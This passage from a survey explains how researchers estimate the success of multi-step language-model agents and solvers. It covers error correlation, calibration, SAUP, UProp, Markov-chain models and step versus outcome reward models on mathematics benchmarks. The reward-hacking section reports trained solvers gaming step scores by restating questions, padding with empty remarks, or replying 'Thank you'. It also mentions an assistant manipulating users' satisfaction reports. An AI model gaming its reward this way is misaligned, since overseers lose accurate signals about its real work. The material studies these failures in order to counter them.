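If each step does come with such a probability, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps, each of which succeeds in 95% of runs, and one failed step makes the whole run fail. If failures occur independently, a run succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

If errors at different steps are not independent, a 20-step run whose steps each succeed 95% of the time can have an overall success rate anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on how the errors are linked. For example, an agent might misunderstand the task in 5 of 100 runs and fail at every step, but make no mistake in the other 95. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole run. Alternatively, step 1 might fail only in runs 1 to 5, step 2 only in runs 6 to 10, and so on until step 20 fails only in runs 96 to 100. Each step still succeeds in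 95 runs, but every run contains exactly one failure, so none succeeds.

For two steps, Lin and colleagues give the link as a formula. If the steps succeed with probabilities s₁ and s₂ and their outcomes have correlation ρ, both succeed with probability

s₁s₂ + ρ √( s₁(1 − s₁) s₂(1 − s₂) ).

If two steps are each 95% likely to be correct, the probability that both are correct is between 90% and 95%. Each further step at 95% lowers the bottom of this range by 5 points, until it reaches zero at step 20. With more than two steps, knowing the correlation between every pair is not enough to determine the probability that all the steps are correct.

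When errors are linked, the probability that every step is correct is usually higher than the product of the individual steps' probabilities. An agent that misreads an order number at the start will probably get several later steps wrong too, so errors are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs have none. Lin and colleagues expected this pattern and later found it in simulated household tasks.

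Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the agent reports 98% confidence at each of twenty steps when the true success rate is 95%, the product of its reports is about 67%, whereas the true chance that every step succeeds is about 36% if the steps are independent. An error of three points, which hardly matters for a single step, grows to 31 points over twenty.

### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated whole

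Better calibration of the step scores would correct the overconfidence, but it would not account for the dependence between steps. Lin and colleagues prove this with an agent that takes two steps, whose outcomes both depend on the same fair coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated at each step, and the product of its reports is 25%. The true rate at which both steps succeed is 50% if each succeeds on heads, but 0% if step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails. The reports are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the reports could tell them apart.

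They want an estimate of the whole run's success that is calibrated separately after each step t. If estimates were 10 percentage points too low after step 2 and 10 too high after step 18, the errors could cancel in a pooled average. The average could then hide overconfidence late in the run, when an agent is most likely to be making a payment. The runs that reach step 18 are also a smaller and different group from those that reach step 2.

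An exact multiplication rule does exist. Let s′ₜ be the probability that step t succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. The probability R that every step succeeds is then

R = s₁ × s′₂ × s′₃ × … × s′_T,

however the errors are linked. In the coin example, s′₂ is 1 if both steps succeed on heads and 0 if they need opposite sides, and the rule gives 50% and 0 as it should. The product goes wrong when someone uses sₜ, the success rate of step t over all runs, in place of s′ₜ.

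The exact rule needs more data than it seems to, because s′ₜ can be estimated only from runs with no failure before step t. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded, about 135 of 1,000 runs reach step 20 without a failure, so the estimates are less precise for later steps.

Lin and colleagues also derive how far the simple product can stray. Change the factors from sₜ to s′ₜ one at a time and add up the changes. Since every other factor is at most 1, the total error can't be larger than the sum of the gaps:

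| R − s₁s₂…s_T | ≤ | s′₂ − s₂ | + | s′₃ − s₃ | + … + | s′_T − s_T |.

For example, suppose three steps each succeed 90% of the time overall, but the second and third succeed 95% and 96% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.729, while the true probability that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.821. The error is about 0.092, within the bound of 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11.

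Each gap has a formula of its own,

s′ₖ − sₖ = ρₖ √( sₖ(1 − sₖ) ) √( (1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁ ),

where Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and a clean record up to that point. The last factor is what makes long runs difficult. It is 0.33 when 90% of runs are still clean, 1 when half are, and 3 when only 10% are, so the same correlation does nine times as much damage late in a long run as it does early on. The bound suffers too. In a 20-step case with 90% success per step, Lin and colleagues find that a correlation of only about 0.13 pushes it above 1, and an error between two probabilities can never exceed 1 anyway. The result is useful for a short derivation or a short refund, and says almost nothing about an agent that works for twenty steps or more unless its errors are nearly unlinked.

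The bound also concerns true success rates, while an agent can only multiply the confidences it reports. Write cₜ for the confidence reported at step t. The error of the reported product splits into two parts:

∏cₜ − R = ( ∏cₜ − ∏sₜ ) − ( R − ∏sₜ ).

Suppose the agent that reports 98% when the truth is 95% has linked errors that raise its real success rate to 50%. Multiplying its reported confidences gives 67%, which is 17 points too high. Misreported confidence adds 31 points to the overestimate, and the linked errors reduce it by 14. Positively linked errors therefore cannot explain why a product greatly overestimates success, and the reported confidences are the place to look.

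Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the right success rate even when the steps' errors share a cause, provided the confidences reflect that cause. Suppose that half of an agent's two-step tasks are easy, with each step succeeding 90% of the time, and half are hard, with each step succeeding 50% of the time, independently of the other step within each kind of task. Each step succeeds 70% of the time overall, which gives a product of 0.49, while the true rate is 0.53, the average of 0.81 and 0.25. But an agent that recognises which kind of task it has will report 0.9 or 0.5 for each step, and the resulting products, 0.81 and 0.25, are the correct rates for easy and hard tasks. The product becomes unreliable when the confidences don't reflect a shared cause, such as an order number that the agent has misread without noticing.

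#### When a failed step is not fatal

All of these results assume that one failed step ruins the whole attempt. This is roughly true of a written derivation, although a model sometimes catches its own mistake. The assumption describes agents poorly, because they retry failed calls, rephrase searches and change plans. If a database query times out and the agent repeats it, one step has failed but the refund still goes through. When recovery is possible, the 95% ceiling in the 20-step example no longer applies, because an agent could fail a step in every run and still finish every task.

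Lin and colleagues describe a way of labelling steps that does not need the assumption. Step t counts as a success exactly when the task can still be completed after it. The timed-out query now counts as a success, since the agent can repeat it. In the version of the coin example where the steps need opposite sides, step 1 never counts as a success, because it either fails beyond repair or makes step 2's failure certain. An agent that reports 50% for step 1 is no longer calibrated, so the false 25% estimate no longer comes from calibrated steps.

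This label removes only the overestimates, though they say it removes the problem of composition. Suppose both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads. Each step still succeeds half the time under the new label, so reports of 50% are calibrated, but their product is 25% when the true probability that both succeed is 50%. A step can count as a success only if all the earlier ones did, so multiplying the scores counts the same failure repeatedly. Using the latest score alone is better, as Zhang and colleagues found for rollout labels.

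The label also has a practical drawback, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can observe during a run whether a successful continuation still exists, and step scores were supposed to solve the problem of estimating this. Trial continuations can provide an estimate in mathematics, but they can't be run on a live customer account.

### SAUP: weighting steps by the agent's situation

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the product. They ask for different inputs and return different kinds of numbers.

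| Method | Signal from each step | Further requirement | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | Token probabilities | Hand-labelled runs, for the learned weights | A score for ranking attempts |
| UProp | Token probabilities of sampled decisions | Repeated runs, with repeated samples at each step | A score for ranking attempts |
| Markov chain | Features such as tool type or error code | Many finished runs with known outcomes | A success probability for each type of situation |

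SAUP, short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, starts from the idea that the same amount of doubt matters more at some steps than at others. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the step uncertainties U₁ to U_N as

U_agent = √( (1/N) Σᵢ (WᵢUᵢ)² ),

a root mean square in which each step has a weight Wᵢ. Squaring makes one very uncertain step count for more than it would in an ordinary average.

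*Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the method, calculates a step's uncertainty by adding the length-adjusted entropy of the agent's reasoning to that of its action. Each step's weight comes from two distances, which a smaller language model computes. "Inquiry drift" is the distance between the original question and what the agent has done so far, and "inference gap" is the distance between the agent's latest thought or action and the observation. In one example, an agent asked whether coffee can help with weight loss looks confident at every step, but it wanders from coffee to appetite and then to commercial diet programmes, and ends with a wrong answer. The drift raises the weight of the later steps, even though their entropies are not unusual.

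In the main version, a hidden Markov model turns the distances into weights. Such a model assumes that an unseen condition changes state over time and affects what one can measure. Here the unseen states are correct, moderately deviated and highly deviated trajectories. People label these states in example runs, and the model learns how the states follow one another and which distances go with each.

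The researchers tested SAUP on agents that answer questions using a search tool. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, ten per subject from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which requires reasoning that the question leaves implicit. The baselines included token likelihood, entropy with and without adjustment for length or meaning, and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. The table gives the AUROC of the best baseline, of an unweighted root mean square, and of SAUP with learned weights.

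| Task | Model | Best baseline | Unweighted | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.669 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 70B | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.638 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
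| StrategyQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |

SAUP beat the best baseline every time, by as much as 19 points. Nearly all of the large gains are on StrategyQA, where the improvement comes from the weights and unweighted combination adds little. With GPT-4o on the other two tasks, the gain is under two points. The learned weights are also not clearly better than simpler ones. On StrategyQA with the 70B model, using the raw distances as weights gave 0.809, against 0.783 for the hidden Markov model. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o, giving later steps more weight reached 0.797. These simpler weights are useful because they don't require hand-labelled runs, which Zhao and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

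Two features of the formula matter for tool use. First, each step's weight multiplies its uncertainty, so a step the agent has no doubt about adds nothing, whatever its weight. The researchers also use a term for numerical stability, which may soften this effect. Second, the distances compare texts, so they can detect an agent that strays from coffee to diet programmes, but a refund call for $65 is about as close to the customer's request as a call for $40.

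SAUP's score is also an average, so it does not grow with the length of the run. Twenty slightly doubtful steps get the same score as four equally doubtful ones, although there are five times as many chances to fail. Users can rank attempts by the score but would need to calibrate it separately to read it as a probability.

### UProp: uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

An agent can appear certain at one step only because it guessed at an earlier one. Suppose a customer's handwritten order number could equally be read as 1182 or 1128, and the agent picks one at random. At the next step, it looks up that order with near certainty, so an uncertainty score based on this step alone would be close to zero, even though the agent looks up the wrong order half the time.

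Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, try to measure this inherited doubt. They split the uncertainty of decision yₜ, as seen from the start of task x, into two parts:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x).

H is entropy. The first part is the uncertainty about this decision that remains once the earlier decisions are known. The second is the *mutual information* between this decision and the earlier ones, or how much knowing the earlier ones reduces the uncertainty about this one. In the example, the look-up has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, before the agent has made any decisions. All of it is inherited from the choice of order number, because the look-up is certain once the agent has made that choice.

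Computing the mutual information exactly would mean exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp samples instead:

1. The model generates ten candidate decisions for step 1.
2. The system picks one of them at random, according to its probability, and carries it out.
3. The model generates ten candidates for step 2, given that choice and its result, and the system again picks one.
4. This continues until the task ends, and the system repeats the whole procedure for ten trajectories.

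A task with 20 steps therefore takes about 2,000 generated decisions. To estimate what a step inherits from the one before, UProp compares the decision chosen there with its nine alternatives. Apart from constants, the estimate is

−log Σₙ exp( −N dₙ² / 2 ),

where dₙ is the distance between the chosen decision and candidate n, and N is the number of candidates. If the candidates are nearly the same, the next step inherits little. If they are far apart, it inherits a lot. A simple comparison of character strings supplies the distances in the experiments.

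The estimate is a rough substitute for mutual information. It doesn't include the decision at the later step, because the approximation makes the probability of that decision cancel out. UProp therefore passes on the same uncertainty whether or not the later step depends on the earlier one. If the agent is uncertain about an order number and then answers an unrelated question about opening hours, UProp still passes the uncertainty about the order number on to that answer.

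Duan and colleagues also count some uncertainty more than once when they add up the steps. They define the total uncertainty of a trajectory as the sum of the uncertainty left in each step once the earlier steps are known, which is the correct formula for joint entropy. But their estimate also includes the uncertainty each step inherits from earlier ones. In the example, the true joint entropy is 0.69, because a single choice settles everything, but their estimate counts that choice at both steps and gives 1.39. Their theorem that the estimate converges to the joint entropy can hold only if no decision depends on an earlier one.

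To keep long runs from scoring high just because they are long, UProp finally divides the sum by Σₜ (1 + inheritedₜ / ownₜ), where "own" is the uncertainty that remains at a step. The result is a weighted average of the steps' own uncertainties, with the largest weights on steps that inherit much more uncertainty than they have themselves. These steps tend to have very little uncertainty of their own, so they can pull the score down. If the look-up has an own uncertainty of 0.01 and inherits 0.69, the final score is about 0.02, while a plain average over the two steps would give 0.35. In this case the correction hides the uncertainty that UProp is meant to reveal. The theory does not settle whether UProp helps, so the case for it rests on experiments.

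Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models on three benchmarks: a set of agent tasks in a Linux operating system, and HotpotQA and StrategyQA with a Wikipedia search tool. They compared it with seven single-step measures, including perplexity, entropy and several measures of agreement in meaning, each combined over the steps by an average or a root mean square. UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks, averaged over the five models, was 0.771, against 0.748 for the best baseline, ordinary entropy averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA it was 0.628 against 0.593. On each of these two benchmarks, UProp scored slightly lower than ordinary entropy with one model.

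They also tested the method with parts removed. Without the inherited part, AUROC on the Linux tasks fell by 4.4 to 6.7 points. This drop overstates the inherited part's value, because the reduced version also did worse than ordinary averaged entropy for four of the five models and only slightly better for the fifth. The full method beats averaged entropy by about two points on average, and both need the same samples. They report that inherited uncertainty makes up most of the total after the first few steps, but this is partly because of how the total is calculated, since step t has t − 1 inherited terms and only one of its own.

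UProp needs token probabilities, many samples and an environment where the same task can be run ten times. It also assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine the tools' responses. This is reasonable for file commands or an encyclopedia, but it makes every observation term in the formula by Oh and colleagues zero, so UProp leaves out customers, outages and anything else that can change the response to the same request. The baselines do not include SAUP, which Duan and colleagues criticize for needing labels from the test domain. A direct comparison on tool-using agents came only later, in *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

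### A Markov chain of success and failure

The third replacement models how a given agent's runs usually go, instead of scoring the uncertainty within each run. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats an agent as a Markov chain, a system that moves between a few states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Some states are stages of work, such as planning or calling a tool. Two others are success and fatal failure, which a run never leaves once it enters them.

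Suppose an agent plans and then calls a tool, and each call has a 70% chance of completing the task, a 20% chance of returning an error that sends the agent back to planning, and a 10% chance of doing irreparable damage. The chance of eventual success, R, is 0.7 + 0.2R, because an agent that gets an error is back where it started. Solving for R gives 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%.

For any number of states, the chance of success within d steps is

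R(d) = e (I − Qᵈ)(I − Q)⁻¹ r.

Q is the matrix of probabilities for moving between working states, r lists the chance of going straight to success from each of them, e marks the starting state, and I is the identity matrix. In the small example, R(2) is 70%, R(4) is 84%, and the values approach 87.5% as more steps are allowed. The product of step confidences falls with every step, but here allowing more steps raises the chance of success because the model includes recovery and only the designated failures are fatal.

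The model can also predict the effect of a local change. If a fallback tool turned half of the fatal calls into recoverable errors, R would become 0.7 / 0.75, or 93%, and the developers could estimate this before running the benchmark again. The same framework covers repeated attempts. If half of the tasks succeed 90% of the time and the rest 50%, the average is 70%. Applying that average to every task gives a 91% chance of at least one success in two independent attempts. The true figure is 87%, because the harder tasks still have only a 50% chance on the second attempt. This makes the formula by Park and colleagues for how many attempts to make less reliable, unless its success probability is specific to the task.

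To build the chain, the method turns each step of past runs into a set of features, groups similar steps into states and counts how often one state follows another. It then checks the fit with two tests. The timing test compares the predicted and actual times to success. The memory test checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions, which would mean that the chain has too short a memory. The memory test is essential because, on 15 sets of artificial runs with a longer memory, it rejected all of the faulty chains while the timing test rejected none.

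A model that considers only an agent's current state can miss the effect of earlier mistakes. "Calling the refund tool" is the same state whether or not the agent misread the order three steps earlier, but the chances of success are very different. One could add separate states for correct and incorrect readings, but during a run nobody knows which one the agent is in. SAUP's hidden Markov model addresses this difficulty by treating the state as unobserved.

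The evidence so far doesn't show how serious this is. In the main test, the method learned chains from 200 artificial runs for each of seven agent designs and predicted the success curves of 200 others to within 5.3 percentage points. But a true Markov chain had generated those runs, so the test shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists, but not whether real agents behave like one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves actual τ-bench runs for a future test because they would first need consistent features for every step.

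The chain also has a narrower use than a process reward model, because it assigns the same chance of success to every run in the same state. A shop can use it to estimate how often its agent will finish within 20 steps, but not to distinguish a careful refund call from a careless one.

### Why guarantees for single steps weaken

Some applications need a firm limit on errors more than they need a good ranking. Suppose a method guarantees an error rate of at most 5% at each step. However the errors are related, the chance that at least one step goes wrong is at most the sum of the chances for each step. The guaranteed limit for the whole run is therefore 5% times the number of steps: 20% for the four lines of the algebra problem, 50% for ten steps, and 100% for twenty, which is no guarantee at all. This limit can't be improved without knowing something about how the errors are related, because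 it is reached exactly in the example where each of 20 steps fails in a different five runs out of 100.

Guaranteeing a low error rate for a whole run takes more data than guaranteeing the same rate for a single step. To keep the error rate of a 20-step run below 5%, each step would need a guaranteed error rate of 0.25%. Showing with 95% confidence that a step fails less than 5% of the time takes about 60 independent examples without a single failure. Showing that it fails less than 0.25% of the time takes about 1,200.

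The guarantee for each step may not hold. Conformal prediction, a widely used method, returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It assumes that new cases are interchangeable with those used to calibrate it, and Lin and colleagues note that this assumption fails when each step depends on the agent's own history.

Treating the whole trajectory as the unit avoids the multiplication. The calibration data are then finished runs with known outcomes, and each run gets one score, so a guarantee about that score does not have to be divided among the steps. Lin and colleagues suggest fitting such a trajectory-level estimate when enough labelled runs are available. These labels are easy to get for mathematics problems with an answer key, but harder for tasks involving refunds.

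## Experiments on mathematics: does scoring steps raise accuracy?

Scorers are easy to compare on problems with an answer key. Usually, one model (the solver) writes many solutions to each problem, each scorer picks one, and a program checks the answer. Researchers also include a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and needs no scorer. Step scores do well in these tests when they rank finished solutions or guide a search. Results are mixed when step scores are used as a reward for training the solver.

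### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison in 2022, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems the system answers incorrectly. The reasoning error covers only solutions with the right answer, and is the share of those in which human readers found a wrong step. For example, one solution gave the correct answer that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but included the wrong step that he goes out "6 face masks every day".

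| Solver's training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers only | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two solvers gave about equally many wrong answers, but the one trained only on final answers produced faulty reasoning far more often. The choice between an outcome scorer and a step scorer mattered much less, probably because the outcome scorer had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and outcome labels, the only labels it was trained on, 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

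The comparison between the two scorers was uneven because the step scorer learned from 1,560 hand-marked solutions, while the outcome scorer learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems. The step scorer also started as a copy of the outcome scorer. The reasoning error rates are rough estimates, since they rest on 200 solutions per system. The step scorer's rate is 0.5% if both readers must agree that a step is wrong and 6.5% if one reader is enough, so the gap between 3.5% and 4.4% means little.

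The researchers doubted that outcome scorers would work as well on other tasks. In mathematics, bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards good steps. Elsewhere, a bad step can improve the measured outcome. They give the example of an assistant that manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction.

### Choosing among many solutions

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. A solver built on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The step scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome scorer fell well short of that and did only slightly better than a majority vote. The step scorer's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

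A larger pool of solutions is more likely to contain a correct one, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the scorer rates highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome scorer's accuracy fell slightly as the pool grew, while the step scorer's did not. The step scorer also ranked a correct solution first on a trigonometry problem that the solver got right in only 0.1% of attempts, or about two in 1,860. A good scorer is most useful on problems like this, where majority voting has almost no chance of picking the right answer.

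The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so it is unclear how much the step labels themselves contributed. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every scorer was trained on the same solutions. They used their large step scorer to label the solutions, then trained one set of small scorers on where the first bad step was and another only on whether there was a bad step. The first set did better at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Because the solutions and the labelling scorer were the same for both sets, the advantage must come from locating the error. A third set, trained on whether the final answer was correct, did worst, which the researchers attribute to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

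This is probably the cleanest evidence for step labels in mathematics. But it depends on already having a good judge of steps, and it is much less certain that one exists for an agent's searches and payments. The evidence also helps explain the earlier near-tie on GSM8K, because in these experiments a small amount of step supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

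The team tested whether the advantage held on new material by using science and mathematics exams that appeared after they had compiled the model's training data. Each scorer chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome scorer | Step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
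| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On all three Advanced Placement exams, the step scorer beat a simple vote and the outcome scorer did worse than the vote. The step scorer's lead in calculus was only three questions. This transfer is modest because the solutions are still written derivations with a single answer, even though chemistry and physics need facts that the mathematics scorer was not trained to check. The researchers say it is unknown how far their results extend beyond mathematics.

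*Math-Shepherd* tested whether rollout labels could replace the human ones. Each scorer chose among 256 solutions, here to the same 500 MATH problems.

| Solver | Majority vote | Outcome scorer | Step scorer | Step scorer with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| Llemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

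The step scorer beat the outcome scorer by 1.7 to 4.1 points, but by only 0.7 to 1.4 on GSM8K, whose problems take fewer steps. Part of the gain disappears when the outcome scorer is also combined with voting. For DeepSeek-67B, the outcome scorer with voting reached 47.0%, and the step scorer with voting beat it by 1.1 points, or five or six problems out of 500.

The *Math-Shepherd* experiments also show that a scorer has to suit its solver. A small scorer judging a larger model's solutions did worse than a majority vote. With LLaMA solvers, a scorer trained on the human labels of PRM800K did worse than one trained on the automatic labels. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to PRM800K's smaller size and to its solutions coming from a GPT-4 model, whose output differs from LLaMA's. But the human labels can work for other solvers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained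 a scorer on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Accuracy on MATH was 62.6%, against 57.4% for a majority vote.

### Guiding a search and training the solver

By 2024 it was doubtful whether automatic step labels were worth producing. *Rewarding Progress* reported that earlier process reward models trained on such labels had improved on outcome models by only 1–2%. It tested scorers that predict how much each step changes a prover's chance of success, using Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH.

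In the search experiment, the system extended many partial solutions at once and kept those with the best combination of current promise and recent progress. It then used an outcome prediction to choose among the finished solutions. This was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome scorer to choose among 128 complete solutions, and it matched that scorer's accuracy with between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation. The comparison changes both the scorer and the search method. When the researchers used the new scorer only to rank complete solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model, the gain was about 4%. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from abandoning weak partial solutions early.

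The choice of prover also matters. The researchers often used the best of four attempts by the solver as the prover, which worked better than the best of two or of 32. For the 27-billion-parameter solver, the 9-billion-parameter model was a more useful prover than the solver's own model.

Adding progress rewards to the outcome reward during training raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The progress rewards also kept the solver's attempts more varied. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the small model trained on outcomes alone was less likely to produce at least one correct solution than it had been before reinforcement learning.

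*Math-Shepherd* had earlier found smaller gains from training. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on MATH rose from 28.6% to 31.3% when it was trained with outcome rewards, and to 33.0% with step rewards. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with outcome rewards and to 84.1% with step rewards.

Before the solver was trained, picking solutions by step score was more accurate than a majority vote on the 500 MATH problems (37.3% against 35.1%). After training, the majority vote was more accurate (42.3% against 41.1%). The researchers concluded that their original scorer was no longer good enough for the improved solver.

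### Reward hacking

A scorer that falls behind does limited harm. The greater danger in training is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its score without improving its work. In a simple case from *Rewarding Progress*, the reward for each step was a strong prover's chance of success from that step, and training produced solvers that only rephrased the question. A strong prover can solve a problem just as well from a restatement as from real progress, so restating the question earned the full reward.

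The Chinese company DeepSeek gave up on process reward models partly for this reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic with rewards only for a correct result and the required format. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The company's researchers list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. They say step scorers are good at ranking solutions and guiding a search, but they found the benefit too small to justify the extra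 computation in large-scale training.

DeepSeek based this judgment on experience and gave no figures for the failed attempt. It also refused to use learned outcome scorers for reasoning, again because of worries about reward hacking. It preferred fixed rules, which are available only where a program can check the result. For agents, the first of the three reasons is weaker, since messages and tool calls are already divided into steps, but the second is stronger.

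Cheng and colleagues traced much of the hacking to training on the sum of step scores, which favours padding. Suppose a scorer gives the four lines of the faulty algebra +0.8, +0.7, −0.9 and −0.2. The total is 0.4, but a solver that stopped after line 2 would score 1.5. In their experiments, the solver learned to write harmless remarks about how to approach the problem without solving it.

Their remedy, PURE, credits each step with the lowest reward still to come. In practice they multiply each step's reward rᵢ by a weight,

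rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T),

and then add up the results as usual. With their setting of T = 0.1, line 3 of the example has 99.9% of the weight. Lines 1 to 3 are each credited with about −0.9, and line 4 with almost nothing. Ten harmless remarks now earn no more than one. The price is that correct lines before the error receive nearly the same penalty as the error itself, which gives up some of the precision that makes step scores attractive.

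The team trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 MATH problems and measured its average accuracy over five sets of competition and university problems, which was 39.5% before training. When the step rewards were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates, and average accuracy had fallen to about 30% by update 80. Using the minimum step reward instead of the sum raised it to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a reward that only checked answers, and took roughly 30% as many updates as the answer-only reward to reach the same accuracy on MATH. The best result, 53.3%, came from using step rewards throughout and adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems.

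These averages somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because they come from the best saved version of each model. The mixture's lead on this model also comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which it scored 82.5% and both alternatives scored 60.0%. On the other four sets, it averaged 45.9% and each alternative averaged 45.3%. The evidence for the mixture is stronger on the other two trained models, where it led by about 2.5 points even without AMC23.

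Taking the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At update 270, correct answers fell sharply while step scores kept rising. The solver had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer rates each step based on what comes before it, so the score cannot reflect that no solution will follow. Taking the minimum does not help because a reply without any mathematics contains no mistake that would lower the score. Reward hacking occurred in every run that relied on step scores alone. Checking answers against the correct ones for a tenth of the problems was enough to stop it.

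Answer checks also leave a loophole. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, the solver learned to reach correct answers through long, highly repetitive solutions. The answer checker accepted them, the step scorer had not been trained on such text, and the run collapsed within five updates.

Adding up step rewards can work. *Math-Shepherd* rewarded every step and reported steady gains, perhaps because it penalised departures from the original model much more heavily than Cheng and colleagues did (a coefficient of 0.04 against 0.001). Progress rewards, as in *Rewarding Progress*, give nothing for padding. Both papers also tied training to something more reliable than step scores alone, the original model in *Math-Shepherd* and the true answers in *Rewarding Progress*.

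### Filtering by the model's own confidence

All of these scorers need training. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), by Fu and colleagues, selects solutions using only the probabilities that the solver computes while writing. At each position it takes the k most likely next tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_k, and defines the confidence as

c = −(1/k) Σⱼ log pⱼ.

A high value means the model is sure, despite the minus sign. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, because the unlikely token's logarithm is large in magnitude, while 0.5 and 0.5 give only 0.69. The method averages these values over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and can score an attempt by its lowest window average. As with the minimum rule for step scores, one bad stretch can then give the whole solution a low score.

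The researchers generated 4,096 attempts at each problem in four sets of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science. They then sampled from these attempts, kept either the most confident 10% or 90% of the sample, and took a vote weighted by confidence. To reduce the amount of text the model generates, a version for live use first completes a few attempts to set a confidence threshold. It then abandons any later attempt whose confidence drops below that threshold, and stops sampling once the votes agree well enough.

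This resembles a search with a step scorer, but it doesn't need labels. If a solver repeats the same mistake with high confidence, however, the wrong answer will win the weighted vote. Length may also distort the score. A longer attempt has more windows, so its lowest window confidence will tend to be lower even if the model's overall confidence is no lower. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines this by treating the confidence values as a signal and the sliding window as a filter.

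The window also has to fit the task. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) cut it from 2,048 tokens to 64 for a rerun on GSM8K with a very small model, because the solutions were much shorter. A refund call is shorter still, and only one or two of its tokens determine whether the amount is $40 or $65. Uncertainty about one of those tokens would barely change the average over a 64-token window.

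### What a gain depends on

These percentages hold only for a particular solver, amount of computation and method of checking answers, and each of these has changed or would change for agents.

A scorer can only choose among the solutions the solver produces. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt and 86.7% by majority vote. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect scorer could have added 3.3 points to the vote, or one problem out of 30. The same model solved 97.3% of the 500 MATH problems used to compare earlier scorers in a single attempt. GSM8K and MATH no longer separate strong models, and gains measured with solvers that failed half the time are a poor guide to the gains available today.

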